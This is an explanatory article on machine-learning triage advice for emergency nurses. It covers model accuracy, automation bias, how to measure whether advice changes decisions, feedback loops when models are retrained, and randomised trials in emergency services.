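# Showing a Triage Model's Advice to Nurses: Effects on Decisions and on Accountability

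## Emergency triage and the models that advise on it

Triage is the sorting of patients by how urgently they need care. In an emergency department, a nurse usually does this within minutes of a patient's arrival, before a doctor has seen the patient. The nurse asks about the chief complaint (the reason for the visit), measures vital signs such as heart rate and oxygen saturation, takes a short history and assigns an acuity level, a category of urgency that largely determines how soon treatment starts. In some hospitals, a machine-learning model now uses the same entries to suggest a level on the nurse's screen. This advice is meant to help nurses miss fewer dangerously ill patients and delay fewer of the others. Even an accurate model may not achieve this, and whether the advice helps is relevant to who should be held accountable for the decision when a patient is harmed.

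### The Emergency Severity Index

Most American emergency departments sort patients with the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), a five-level scale on which 1 is most urgent and 5 least. Two emergency physicians, Richard Wuerz and David Eitel, devised it in 1998. The Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023), the manual for the current fifth version, reports that 94% of departments use it.

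The nurse works through four questions in a fixed order. The nurse first asks whether the patient needs a lifesaving intervention now, such as help with breathing or adrenaline for a severe allergic reaction. If so, the level is 1. If not, the nurse asks whether the situation is high-risk. A patient who could easily deteriorate, is newly confused, or is in severe pain or distress belongs in level 2. For patients who seem stable, the nurse then estimates how many kinds of resource the visit will use. All blood and urine tests together count as one resource and an X-ray as another, while tablets and simple dressings count as none. Two or more kinds give level 3, one gives level 4 and none gives level 5. Finally, the nurse checks the vital signs and considers a more urgent level if an adult has a heart rate above 100, more than 20 breaths a minute or an oxygen saturation below 92%.

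Levels 1 and 2 therefore measure danger, and levels 3 to 5 mostly measure workload. The patient's wait also changes between levels 2 and 3. Doctors see high-acuity patients within minutes, and many departments send low-acuity patients to a separate fast stream. Level 3 patients get neither and wait longest. They make up 50 to 70% of everyone who comes in, according to ACEP Now (2023), a magazine for emergency physicians. A patient with a bleeding brain who is assigned to level 3 joins a large, slow queue of people who are mostly in no danger.

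Crowding also affects the levels that nurses record. The handbook describes triage nurses who based the level on how many beds were free, and colleagues who pressed them to downgrade a patient when the department was full. The fifth version dropped two questions from the high-risk step partly for this reason. A recorded ESI level is therefore an imperfect measure of the nurse's judgment about the patient, which matters for any model trained on these levels.

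### What undertriage and overtriage cost

Undertriage means rating a patient as less urgent than a reference standard does, and overtriage means rating a patient as more urgent. How common they are depends on the standard. In *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*, Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023) judged the triage of 5.3 million adult visits to 21 hospitals in northern California by what happened afterwards. A level 3 patient who later needed an emergency drug or procedure on the study's list counted as undertriaged. A level 2 or 3 patient who used fewer than two kinds of resource counted as overtriaged.

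By this measure, nurses undertriaged 3.3% of patients and overtriaged 28.9%. The undertriage rate looks small because few patients are critically ill. Nurses had put only 66% of the critically ill patients in level 1 or 2. The largest group of undertriaged patients had been placed in level 3 but belonged in level 2, and the emergency drug they most often received was concentrated dextrose, which treats dangerously low blood sugar. Rates of undertriage varied threefold between hospitals. The method assumes that the nurse could have known exactly what each patient would turn out to need, but some undertriaged patients will have got worse after triage in ways no nurse could have predicted.

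The harm from undertriage is mainly delay. Sax, Warton and colleagues (2025), in *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions*, measured this delay in 5,929 patients with one of three time-sensitive conditions. Among patients with bleeding around the brain, doctors ordered blood-pressure drugs after about 118 minutes for those undertriaged and 85 minutes for those correctly triaged, though the brain scan came only 2.4 minutes later for the undertriaged. Undertriaged patients with a tear in the aorta had their scan ordered 8.9 minutes later and a heart-slowing drug ordered 17.6 minutes later, and they stayed in the emergency department 64 minutes longer. A more accurate triage level helps a patient only if some part of their care depends on it. For heart attacks of the kind that show on an electrocardiogram, undertriage made practically no difference to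 the first tests, because all the hospitals had a protocol under which triage nurses arranged a rapid electrocardiogram.

Overtriage harms other patients. When a bed and a nurse go to someone who could have waited, they are unavailable to a patient who needs them urgently. A department that put every patient in level 2 would have almost no undertriage, but staff could no longer use the levels to decide whom to treat first.

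### KATE: predicting the level an expert would give

Much of the current interest in triage advice goes back to *Improving Emergency Department ESI Acuity Assignment Using Machine Learning* (2020). Ivanov, Wolf and colleagues developed the company Mednition's model KATE from 166,175 past visits to two American hospitals.

KATE uses the information the nurse has entered by the end of triage. Software breaks the free-text notes into phrases and matches them against a large dictionary of medical terms, recording "chest pain" and "denies chest pain" as different facts. It sorts phrases about time, such as "a few days", into coarse bins. It then counts how many vital signs fall in a risk zone and how many are missing, and checks whether the complaint matches one of the high-risk presentations in the ESI handbook. These facts, together with age, sex, vital signs, pain score, mode of arrival and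 medical history, are the inputs to a gradient-boosted tree model, a long series of decision trees in which each new tree is trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. The developers left ethnicity and socioeconomic status out of the inputs. The model outputs an ESI level.

A model trained only on the triage levels nurses assigned would also learn their mistakes. Ivanov and colleagues therefore asked three experts, an emergency nurse with a doctorate and two emergency physicians, to review 19,652 records in which KATE's prediction differed from the nurse's level. The experts changed the nurse's level in 59% of these records, and KATE was trained on both the corrected and uncorrected records.

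The expert team also set the correct answers for the test. They independently rated each of 800 randomly sampled records without seeing the nurse's level, then settled disagreements by discussion, using the handbook. They dropped 71 records that had too little information to rate or on which they could not agree. On the remaining 729, KATE matched the experts' final answer 75.9% of the time, and the nurses who had seen the patients matched it 59.8% of the time. The gap was much larger at the boundary between levels 2 and 3. Of the 145 patients whom the experts put in level 2, KATE rated 80% correctly and the nurses 41.4%. KATE also rated 6.9% of the experts' level 3 patients too high, against 7.9% for the nurses, so its better result at level 2 did not come from overrating more level 3 patients.

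These numbers should be treated with some caution. Each expert, working alone, matched the team's final answer only 72 to 78% of the time, so KATE came about as close to the consensus as one of the team's members did. Unlike the nurses, KATE had also learned from the team's corrections. The experts read records at leisure, while the nurses had rated live patients in a working department. A nurse who was right for a reason missing from the notes would count as wrong. Mednition funded the work, and all but one of the authors were its employees or contractors. The ESI handbook gives a similar figure for nurses' accuracy at the high-risk question, about 43%, but it cites this same research, and two of its four contributors also co-wrote the KATE study. The Californian data support the finding better, because a different method also showed nurses missing about a third of critically ill patients.

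No nurse saw KATE's suggestions during the study. Ivanov and colleagues left the effect of real-time feedback on nurses, and any effect on deaths or patient flow, to future research.

### TriageGO: predicting what will happen to the patient

Whereas KATE estimates which level an expert would choose, TriageGO estimates the chance of three events and derives a triage level from those estimates. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) describes this method. Three of the paper's eight authors work for Danaher Diagnostics, a medical technology company.

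The tool uses the patient's age, sex, mode of arrival, vital signs, chief complaint and active medical problems. Algorithms fitted to the hospital use these to predict the probability of critical care (admission to intensive care, or death in hospital), of emergency surgery (an operation within 12 hours of leaving the emergency department) and of admission to hospital. If the probability of critical care or surgery passes a threshold, the tool recommends level 1 or 2. Otherwise it recommends level 3, 4 or 5 based on the probability of admission.

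An invented patient shows the steps. A woman of 68 with kidney disease walks in and says that she has felt weak and feverish for two days. The nurse enters a heart rate of 112, a systolic blood pressure of 104, 22 breaths a minute, an oxygen saturation of 94% and a temperature of 38.4°C. Suppose the tool puts her chance of critical care at 7%, of emergency surgery at 1% and of admission at 58%. Suppose also that the hospital's thresholds, which are illustrative here like all the other numbers, are these:

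- level 1 if critical care or surgery reaches 20%
- level 2 if either reaches 5%
- below that, level 3 if admission reaches 15%, level 4 if it reaches 3%, and level 5 otherwise

Her 7% chance of critical care is between 5% and 20%, so the recommendation is level 2. Her high chance of admission does not affect it.

The tool also has to give a reason for its advice. It uses Shapley values, which assign each input a share of the difference between the patient's predicted risk and the average risk. If the average chance of critical care is 2%, her heart rate might add 2 percentage points, her blood pressure 1.5, her age 1 and her kidney disease 1, while arriving on foot subtracts 0.5, for a predicted risk of 7%. Software turns the largest contributions into a short explanation, and within seconds the nurse sees something like "level 2: fast heart rate, low blood pressure for age". The nurse can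 still choose another level.

A nurse who followed the ESI steps could have assigned this patient level 2 or level 3. She needs no lifesaving intervention, and whether she counts as high-risk is a judgement. If the nurse decides she is not, she starts at level 3 because she will need several resources, and the nurse then has to reconsider that level because of her heart rate and breathing. The model's advice is relevant in cases like this, but it depends on a threshold that the hospital chose, not the nurse. If the hospital had set the threshold for level 2 at 8%, the same prediction would have led to a recommendation of level 3. A lower threshold catches more patients who are about to deteriorate, but it also moves more patients to the front of the queue who are not about to deteriorate.

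Ivanov and colleagues object to this whole approach because a model that learns from admissions and deaths is unlikely to rate as urgent those patients who need immediate treatment but then go home. These include people with an opioid overdose, a severe allergic reaction or very low blood sugar. According to the ESI handbook, even some level 1 patients leave the hospital the same day. The Californian finding that dextrose was the most common emergency drug among undertriaged patients also supports the objection. In TriageGO's favour, an intensive-care admission is a recorded event and does not depend on three people's reading of a chart.

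### How accurate the models are now

The two tools reflect two meanings of a "correct" triage decision. Expert-set labels fit the task because the experts judge the same question as the nurse, but these labels are opinions, and experts differ. Patient outcomes are facts, but they come after triage and care changes them. If a nurse spots a serious infection, assigns level 2 and the team treats it quickly, the patient may never need intensive care, and the record will then show a patient at low risk. Admission is also a loose guide to urgency. *Comparing Machine Learning and Nurse Predictions for Hospital Admissions* (Nover, Bai and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors in six New York hospitals admitted 65% of level 1 patients and only 39% of level 2 patients.

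Nover and colleagues ran the largest direct comparison of nurses and a model. For two months in 2024, 574 triage nurses recorded at the end of triage whether they expected each patient to be admitted. Over 46,912 visits, the nurses were right 81.6% of the time. A model trained on earlier visits from a set of 1.8 million was right 85.4% of the time, and it identified 71% of the patients who were admitted, against 65% for the nurses. The model's lead over the nurses was much smaller than KATE's, and triage nurses do not normally have to predict admission.

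The study also added the nurse's prediction to the model's as a vote, which gave 86.2% accuracy, compared with 86.7% for the model alone at the same setting. The model already used the nurse's judgement, because its inputs included the nurse's ESI level, which was one of its strongest single predictors, and the nurse's notes. The result therefore does not show that nurses have nothing to add. The nurses could also answer only yes or no and could not indicate how confident they were, although earlier research that Nover and colleagues cite had found that nurses beat an objective score when they felt confident. The study did not test the model in live use.

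Ashour and El-Banna (2026) systematically reviewed 27 studies of triage technology. Four studies that predicted critical illness or deterioration in adults gave a combined area under the curve of 0.874. This means that a model would assign a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who deteriorated than to one who did not about 87% of the time. In studies that directly compared a model with conventional triage, the model's area under the curve was 0.065 to 0.12 higher. Ashour and El-Banna warn that these figures do not show that the models improve patient outcomes or are ready for use. The area under the curve averages over all possible thresholds, but a hospital has to pick one. In their projections, which are based on assumptions rather than observed patients, model-assisted triage would miss 12 to 38 fewer critically ill patients per 10,000 visits and raise 45 to 120 more false alarms.

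Large language models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots, are the newest candidates for advising on triage, and their results vary widely. Aygun, Imdat and Dalgic (2026), in *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?*, compared nurses and two chatbots with paediatricians who assessed the same 1,505 children in Istanbul. ChatGPT 4o agreed with the paediatricians on 76.1% of the children, the nurses on 53.1% and Grok 3 on 47.0%. Grok 3 identified 97.7% of the level 2 children but overtriaged more than a third of the whole sample. The nurses identified 37% of the level 2 children, and did much better with children who had a chronic illness than with the rest. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026) tested five models on records with triage levels assigned by humans. The best model matched the recorded level only 44.3% of the time and put 78% of level 1 patients in level 2.

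All these tests give the model a finished summary. Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, gave six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, either a complete record or a conversation between nurse and patient that grew turn by turn. They scored agreement with the correct ESI level on a scale where 1 is perfect, 0 is chance and large errors lower the score more than small ones. On complete records the best model scored 0.70. Every model did worse on the conversations, and seeing more turns did not improve the scores. Deleting the opening exchange about the chief complaint changed the answers, but deleting the later turns had little effect. When asked, the models could pick out warning signs from the later turns, but those signs did not move their ESI levels in the right direction. On 50 conversations in which each rater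 could choose when to commit to a level, three clinicians scored 0.89 or higher and the best model scored 0.295.

Language models wrote most of these conversations because privacy rules prevent the use of real ones, but 50 that clinicians wrote produced the same pattern. Newer models may do better. The result is not direct evidence against KATE or TriageGO, which use structured entries and notes rather than conversations. It does show that much of a model's accuracy on records depends on the nurse, who has already decided what to ask and what to record.

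### Why an accurate model need not make a better nurse

Suppose a nurse working alone rates 60 of 100 patients correctly and a model rates 76 correctly, close to the figures for KATE. The model might be right about all 60 patients the nurse rated correctly and 16 of the 40 the nurse got wrong. Or it might be right about all 40 of the nurse's errors and wrong about 24 patients the nurse rated correctly. In the second case, a nurse who accepted only the model's correct advice would score 100, and one who accepted only its wrong advice would score 36. A nurse who always followed the model would score 76, and one who ignored it would score 60. These scores differ only because the nurses accept different advice from the same model, and a study of stored records cannot measure which advice nurses accept.

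Nurses may accept wrong advice for several reasons, including automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion despite contrary evidence. They may also reject good advice because the patient looks well. Testing newer models on written cases does not show how nurses respond to the advice. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, Cai, Bi and colleagues (2026) tested six systems, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, on 50 invented cases, again without nurses to receive the advice.

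### Forms of advice

"Showing the nurse the model's advice" covers several arrangements, and a result from one may not hold for another.

Systems differ in when they show their advice. If the suggestion appears before the nurse has settled on a level, it can shape the assessment. A nurse who reads that a fast heart rate points to level 2 may look harder for an infection, or may accept the level and stop asking questions. If the system waits until the nurse has entered a level, the advice works as a second opinion, and the hospital has a record of what the nurse would have done without it. This adds a step for a nurse who has a few minutes per patient. In Nover and colleagues' study, the nurses entered a level first but were never shown the model's prediction.

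The content of the advice also varies. A suggested level, as in TriageGO, is in the form the nurse needs, and the nurse can accept it with a click. With a risk score, such as a 7% chance of critical care, the nurse has to decide what that risk calls for. A ranking gives the order in which patients should be seen but not how urgent their cases are, so the patient at the top of the list on a quiet night may be quite well. *Assessing acuity in pediatric emergency department triage* (Narang, Addo and colleagues, 2026) tested the kind of comparison that could be used to build a ranking. Given pairs of children's notes, GPT-5-mini picked the more urgent child 73% of the time. It was less accurate when the two children were closer in acuity, which is when a nurse would most want help.

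Some systems could show advice only when the model and the nurse disagree. The nurse would then not get a message for every patient, but may take the absence of one as confirmation when the model has made the same mistake. A hospital can also limit the alert to cases where the model rates the patient as more urgent than the nurse did. This alert can correct undertriage but not overtriage, so if nurses follow it, the average urgency they assign across the department can only increase.

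## How to tell whether advice changed a decision

When a nurse sees advice to assign level 2 and does so, the advice may have changed the decision, or the nurse may have been going to choose level 2 anyway. To tell which, a researcher has to know what nurses would have done without the advice. Aviation researchers studied this problem before hospitals began to show triage advice, and much of the vocabulary comes from their work.

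### Automation bias, from cockpits to clinical software

By the 1990s, cockpit computers were calculating fuel-efficient routes and diagnosing faults, and pilots had to decide when to believe them. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) traces the term "automation bias" to work that Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka published in 1996. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied airline pilots in simulated flights and defined the bias as errors that come from using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", which means accepting the computer's answer instead of continuing to look for information.

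The bias produces two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice without checking it or despite evidence against it, as when a nurse accepts a suggested level 4 for a patient with a brain bleed. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a nurse using a system that shows only alerts looks less closely at the same patient because no alert has appeared.

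*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment that measured both. Eighty students completed eight simulated flights, tracking a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. They knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges were always right. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions for another six. On average, the aided students missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events, and the unaided students missed 0.18. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions.

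The students with the aid still did better overall, with 88.7 correct responses compared with 83.7 for the unaided students. They gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events the aid handled properly and about six fewer on the other 12. With a less reliable aid, they could have done worse overall than the unaided students. They underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 82% when it was really 94%, but most still made errors by following it.

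The same errors occur with clinical software. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment in which 120 medical students, not nurses, prescribed for nine invented patients. Each patient's list included one drug that was dangerous for them. Students missed it in 49.1% of scenarios without alerts and in 8.3% with correct alerts. In other scenarios, the software failed to flag the dangerous drug and warned about a safe one instead. Students then missed the danger in 77.8% of cases. They also withheld the safe drug in 64.3%, compared with 7.4% when there were no alerts. The researchers had told them that alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always check the built-in drug reference. Because every faulty scenario combined a missed danger with a false alarm, the study cannot separate the effect of the missing alert from the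 distraction of the false one.

Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) argue in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* that complacency is only part of the explanation. They had studied software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms for the specialists who read them. Earlier research had found that the software helped on average or made no difference. They found that it reduced errors by some readers on some cases and increased errors by some readers on others, even though readers reported distrusting it. False prompts may increase errors because they take time to dismiss, which leaves less time to search the rest of the image. A reader who would once have recalled a woman because of a faint shadow may also now wait for a prompt. Similarly, a triage nurse who used to put vaguely unwell patients in level 2 to be safe might choose level 3 when no alert appears.

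Showing people the contrary evidence does not always help either. In experiments on a simulated spacecraft life-support system, Manzey and colleagues found signs that people made errors of commission in three ways. Some did not check the relevant readings, some saw that the readings contradicted the aid but discounted them, and some looked at the readings without taking them in. Requiring nurses to open the vital signs before accepting a suggested level would address only the failure to check.

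### Too much reliance and too little

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) gave the two opposite failures their usual names. Misuse is over-reliance on automation, and disuse is neglecting or under-using it. Both can be serious. In *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) describe how the cruise ship Royal Majesty drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not step in. They also cite paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

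Parasuraman and Riley identify false alarms as a common cause of disuse, and they blame designers who set an alarm's threshold without considering how rare the danger is. Suppose 10 of 1,000 patients at triage are critically ill, and an alert catches nine of them but also goes off for 10% of the other 990. Nurses will see 108 alerts, of which 99 are false. A nurse who learns to click past the alerts is responding sensibly to experience, but will also click past the nine correct ones.

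Lee and See recommend calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches what the system can do. They define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the person is uncertain and vulnerable. Reliance is the behaviour that may or may not follow. A nurse may trust a triage tool but have no time to read its explanation, or distrust it but accept the triage level it suggests because overriding takes three more clicks. A survey of nurses' trust therefore cannot establish whether the advice changed what they did.

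Lee and See add that trust should be specific. A nurse might do well to trust a tool on one kind of patient and doubt it on another. For example, Ivanov and colleagues expect models trained on admissions and deaths to underrate opioid overdoses, so general trust in an accurate tool would mislead a nurse in those cases.

### Agreement rates and hidden advice

The agreement rate, the share of recorded triage levels that match the model's advice, is the easiest figure for a hospital to compute. It requires no comparison group and no judgment about which level was correct. But it includes all the patients for whom the nurse would have chosen the model's level without seeing its advice.

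In the earlier example, the nurse is right for 60 of 100 patients and the model for 76. If the model is equally likely to be wrong whether or not the nurse is, both are right for roughly 46 patients (0.60 × 0.76 × 100), only the model for 30, only the nurse for 14, and neither for 10. A nurse who has never seen the advice will therefore match it for at least 46 patients, and for about 55 if the two make the same mistake whenever both are wrong. A hospital could thus report 55% agreement after launch even if the tool had changed no decisions.

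Researchers can measure whether advice changed decisions by running the model for every patient and showing its output for only some. Wang and Baiocchi (2026) call the hidden version "silently deployed" in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*. The system stores the advice it would have shown, so researchers can count how often nurses match advice they cannot see. Suppose whether the advice is shown is decided at random, and nurses match hidden advice for 55% of patients and visible advice for 70%. Showing the advice then changed at least 15 decisions in every 100. MADLAD, a randomised trial in ambulance dispatch, used hidden advice as its comparison. Comparing the months before and after a launch gives weaker evidence, because patients, staffing and crowding also change.

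If the system shows advice only after nurses enter their own triage level, a hospital can also count the individual decisions they change after seeing it, which it can't do by comparing groups. But entering a level first may itself affect what nurses decide. A nurse who has already typed "level 3" may want to defend it, and one who expects a second opinion may think less carefully before entering a level.

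### How accurate nurses become with advice

A changed decision may be better or worse than the original, so the useful measure is the switch rate, calculated separately for good and bad advice. If nurse and model err independently, the accuracy of nurses who see the advice is:

advised accuracy = h + a(1 − h)s − (1 − a)h·w

Here h is the nurse's accuracy without advice, and a is the model's accuracy. The rate at which nurses switch to the model's answer is s when only the model is right and w when only the nurse is right. The formula starts with h, adds the errors that the advice corrects, and subtracts the correct decisions that it turns into errors.

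With h = 0.60 and a = 0.76, this comes to 60 + 30.4s − 14.4w correct decisions per 100 patients. Nurses who always switch score 76, the same as the model. Nurses who switch half the time in both situations score 68. If they accept 80% of the good advice and only 20% of the bad (s = 0.8 and w = 0.2), they score about 81, better than either nurse or model alone. With these accuracies, advice helps as long as s is more than about half of w, so nurses can benefit without being very discerning, but they need to be more discerning to outperform the model. At s = 0.8, w has to stay below about 0.58 for them to do so.

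Agreement rates cannot distinguish these outcomes. If nurses switch to the advice in 80% of cases where only the advice is right (s = 0.8) and 20% of cases where only their first judgment is right (w = 0.2), they match the advice for about 73 patients in 100, not counting those whom both would get wrong. Nurses who switch in 61% of both kinds of case match it equally often, but they are right about only 70 patients in 100, compared with 81 for the first group.

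People may also make too little use of a good model. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a trial in which physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

A trial with hidden advice can estimate both switch rates if someone establishes the correct level for each patient. Suppose that, when the advice was right, nurses chose the correct level for 60% of patients with the advice hidden and 92% with it visible. The advice corrected 32 of the 40 errors per 100 patients, so s is 0.8. When the advice was wrong, accuracy fell from 60% with it hidden to 48% with it visible. The advice turned 12 of the 60 correct decisions per 100 patients into errors, so w is 0.2. These calculations assume that seeing the advice never makes a nurse move away from the level it suggests,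 and never leads a nurse to a correct level that neither the nurse nor the model had chosen. The formula also counts all errors equally, although sending a dying patient to the waiting room is much worse than seeing a patient with a sprained ankle too soon.

In practice, the nurse's and the model's errors are unlikely to be independent. Both work from the same vital signs and the same account of the symptoms, so a misleading presentation will tend to cause both to err. The table compares independent errors with complete overlap, where the nurse is wrong about every patient the model is wrong about. With complete overlap, only the model is right about 16 patients, and the nurse is never right when the model is wrong.

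| Switching by nurses | Correct per 100, independent errors | Correct per 100, complete overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 60 | 60 |
| Half the time in both situations | 68 | 68 |
| Always | 76 | 76 |
| s = 0.8, w = 0.2 | 81.4 | 72.8 |
| s = 1, w = 0 | 90.4 | 76 |

Overlap between nurses' mistakes and the model's makes no difference to nurses who switch to the model's advice equally often whether it is right or wrong. It reduces the advantage of nurses who choose well, because they have fewer of the model's mistakes to catch. With complete overlap, even perfect judgement makes nurses only as accurate as the model. A hospital that wants nurses and a model to do better together than either does alone should therefore look for a model that makes different mistakes from its nurses, even if another model is slightly more accurate overall.

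### A simulation of how accurate advice must be

In *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*, Tajima (2026) asks how accurate advice must be to keep nurses' errors below a chosen limit. The simulation predicts reliance, the probability that a nurse follows the advice, which rises with the model's accuracy and the task's complexity and falls with the nurse's experience. The error rate is reliance multiplied by the share of advice that is wrong. For a novice on a complex task with a model that is right 70% of the time, reliance is about 0.88, so errors occur in about 26% of decisions (0.88 × 0.30).

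Tajima ran 27 combinations of model accuracy, nurse experience and task complexity, and calculated the minimum accuracy needed to limit errors for each kind of nurse and task. For novices on complex tasks, the model has to be right 78% of the time to keep errors below 20%, and 89% of the time to keep them below 10%. For nurses with ten years' experience on simple tasks, the figures are 54% and 81%.

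The link between accuracy and reliance comes from three experiments in which online workers, not nurses, predicted whether people at speed-dating events would want to meet again. Tajima used nine averages from these experiments and read seven of them off published graphs by eye. The effects of experience and complexity are assumptions based on theory. Tajima calls the thresholds illustrative and considers the ordering of nurses and tasks more useful than the exact numbers.

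The measure of reliance is also doubtful, because some of the experiments recorded only whether workers agreed with the model. In one, the model was right half the time, and workers gave the same answer as the model in 64% of cases. On a yes-or-no question, they would have matched about half of its answers without seeing them, if their errors were independent of the model's. Counting all 64% as cases where workers followed the model therefore overstates its influence on them.

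A larger problem is that the main version counts only errors from following wrong advice. It sets h to 1 in the accuracy formula, which assumes that nurses are never wrong on their own. Advice can only harm their accuracy, so the thresholds describe how much harm a hospital would tolerate and leave out any benefit. Tajima also tested a version in which nurses make their own mistakes. If they are right 60% of the time on their own, the threshold for novices on complex tasks under the 10% limit rises from 89% to 92%. This version sets s equal to w in the same formula, so it assumes that nurses follow good and bad advice equally often.

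The results depend heavily on that assumption. In another variant, where nurses follow wrong advice only half as often as the main version predicts, the accuracy needed to keep novices' errors on complex tasks below 20% drops from 78% to 52%. Nurses' ability to recognise bad advice affects this threshold more than almost anything else in the simulation, but Tajima had no data on it from nurses.

### How repeated exposure changes nurses' use of advice

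Switch rates measured in a nurse's first week with a tool may not last. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 addressed the possibility that people's behaviour changes as they use the system. They separate three effects, which I illustrate with an invented example. In the sixth month of a trial, nurses who have never had advice judge 60% of patients correctly. Nurses who see it for the first time that month judge 70% correctly, and nurses who have had it throughout judge 66% correctly. Nurses who had it for five months and have just lost it judge 56% correctly.

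The immediate effect is the 10 points that advice adds on first use. The habituation effect is the 4 points that nurses lose as they get used to it. Together they give the 6-point benefit that a hospital would see that month if every nurse had used the tool from the start. The skilling effect compares nurses whose advice has been taken away with nurses who never had it, and here it is also a loss of 4 points. A trial that reported only the 6-point benefit would not show that the tool was becoming less useful, or that nurses who had used it would do worse without it than if they had never had it.

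The 4-point loss from habituation could mean that nurses had stopped questioning the advice or that they had stopped reading it. These call for opposite remedies, and Wang and Baiocchi recommend interviews to find out which is happening. Experience with an aid can lead to either response. In Manzey and colleagues' experiments, seeing the aid fail affected people more than seeing it work. But a triage nurse may never learn what happened to a patient after the handover, and so may not discover which advice was wrong.

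The evidence of lost skill comes from physicians. Sánchez reports one before-and-after study of colonoscopies done without AI assistance. Doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of these examinations before they began using AI routinely and in 22.4% afterwards. Sánchez treats the drop as a signal that needs testing, because a single study of this design cannot rule out other changes over the same period as the cause.

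Exposure also complicates a common kind of trial that randomizes, for each patient, whether the nurse sees the advice. What a nurse learns from seeing advice for some patients can affect decisions about the others. The nurse also gets less practice with the tool than one who sees advice for every patient. Wang and Baiocchi worked out the resulting error for yes-or-no decisions. Suppose the advice is right 76% of the time, nurses see it for half their patients, and long, constant exposure would make them 20 percentage points more likely to agree with it, whether it is right or wrong. The trial would then understate the benefit of showing the advice for every patient by about 5 percentage points (0.5 × 0.52 × 0.20, where 0.52 is 0.76 − 0.24).

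Their alternative is to randomise nurses instead of patients. Some nurses always have the advice, some never do, and others gain or lose it on staggered dates. This design needs many more nurses to give a precise answer. It also assumes that nurses do not influence one another, which is doubtful in a department where they talk about the tool and compete for the same beds. Wang and Baiocchi suggest randomising whole sites in such cases.

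### Advised decisions as training data

Wang and Baiocchi assume that the model stays the same throughout the trial. Once the model is in use, a developer may retrain it on recent records, which include decisions that the model influenced.

If a model learns from the levels nurses assign, its advice can distort the records used to test it and train its successors. In the example with accuracies of 60% and 76%, the nurse's own level matched the model's correct answer for 46 patients in 100. If nurses switch to the model's level in half the disagreements where one side is right, matches rise to 68. A developer who scores the model against recorded levels will see its accuracy rise by 22 points even though the model has not changed. In 15 of the extra matches, the advice corrected a nurse's mistake. In the other seven, the nurse would have rated the patient correctly, but the record now contains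 the model's mistake. A new model trained on these records will learn those mistakes as correct answers. KATE's original training data came from visits before any nurse had seen its suggestions, but records from hospitals that now use it could have this problem.

Prompt treatment can already make patients look low-risk in outcome records, and a tool such as TriageGO adds to the problem if it speeds up treatment. Suppose 10 of every 100 patients with a certain combination of signs need intensive care, and the tool recommends level 2 for any risk above 8%. Nurses follow the advice, doctors treat these patients sooner, and only six need intensive care. A model retrained on the new records would estimate their risk at 6% and recommend level 3. Later patients would then lose the early treatment that had lowered the risk. An evaluation based on the same records would count the four prevented admissions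 as false alarms.

Hiding the advice for a random share of patients would give developers decisions and outcomes that the model had not influenced. But it would also withhold advice that might help those patients, which becomes harder to justify as evidence of benefit grows. Storing the triage level a nurse enters before seeing the advice is easier to justify, but it doesn't show what would have happened to the patient without the advice.

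## Randomised trials in working emergency services

In trials at ambulance dispatch centres in Denmark and Sweden and in a Dutch emergency department, researchers randomly chose the live cases in which staff saw a model's output. The Danish alerts made no statistically clear difference. The Swedish advice moved about 27 of every 100 decisions towards the model's choice. In the Netherlands, physicians saw a risk score for 644 patients and changed one treatment plan.

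### Copenhagen: alerts for cardiac arrest

When someone's heart stops outside hospital, survival depends heavily on a bystander starting chest compressions. The emergency dispatcher has to recognise the arrest before telling the caller what to do. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) tested whether a model could help dispatchers in Copenhagen recognise more arrests. About 70% of the dispatchers were nurses and the rest were paramedics. The researchers knew of no other published study of a model that analysed a live emergency conversation and advised the person handling it.

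The model analysed the words spoken on each call and recalculated the probability of cardiac arrest every second. When the probability passed a set threshold, a computer randomly assigned the call to an alert group or a control group. In the alert group, a conspicuous message appeared on the dispatcher's main screen. Dispatchers could ignore it, but if they heeded it, they were instructed to send an ambulance and a physician-staffed vehicle immediately. In the control group, the system recorded the time of the alert but did not display it.

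Between September 2018 and December 2019, the model processed 169,049 calls, and 5,242 of the calls it flagged entered the trial. The researchers excluded 4,588 of these, mostly because the Danish cardiac arrest registry showed that no arrest had occurred. That left 318 calls with a visible alert and 336 with a hidden one. Dispatchers recognised 93.1% of the arrests when the alert was visible and 90.5% when it was hidden, a difference that chance could explain (P = .15). They took about 1.7 minutes to recognise an arrest in both groups. They began instructions for chest compressions in 64.8% of calls with visible alerts and 61.9% of calls with hidden ones.

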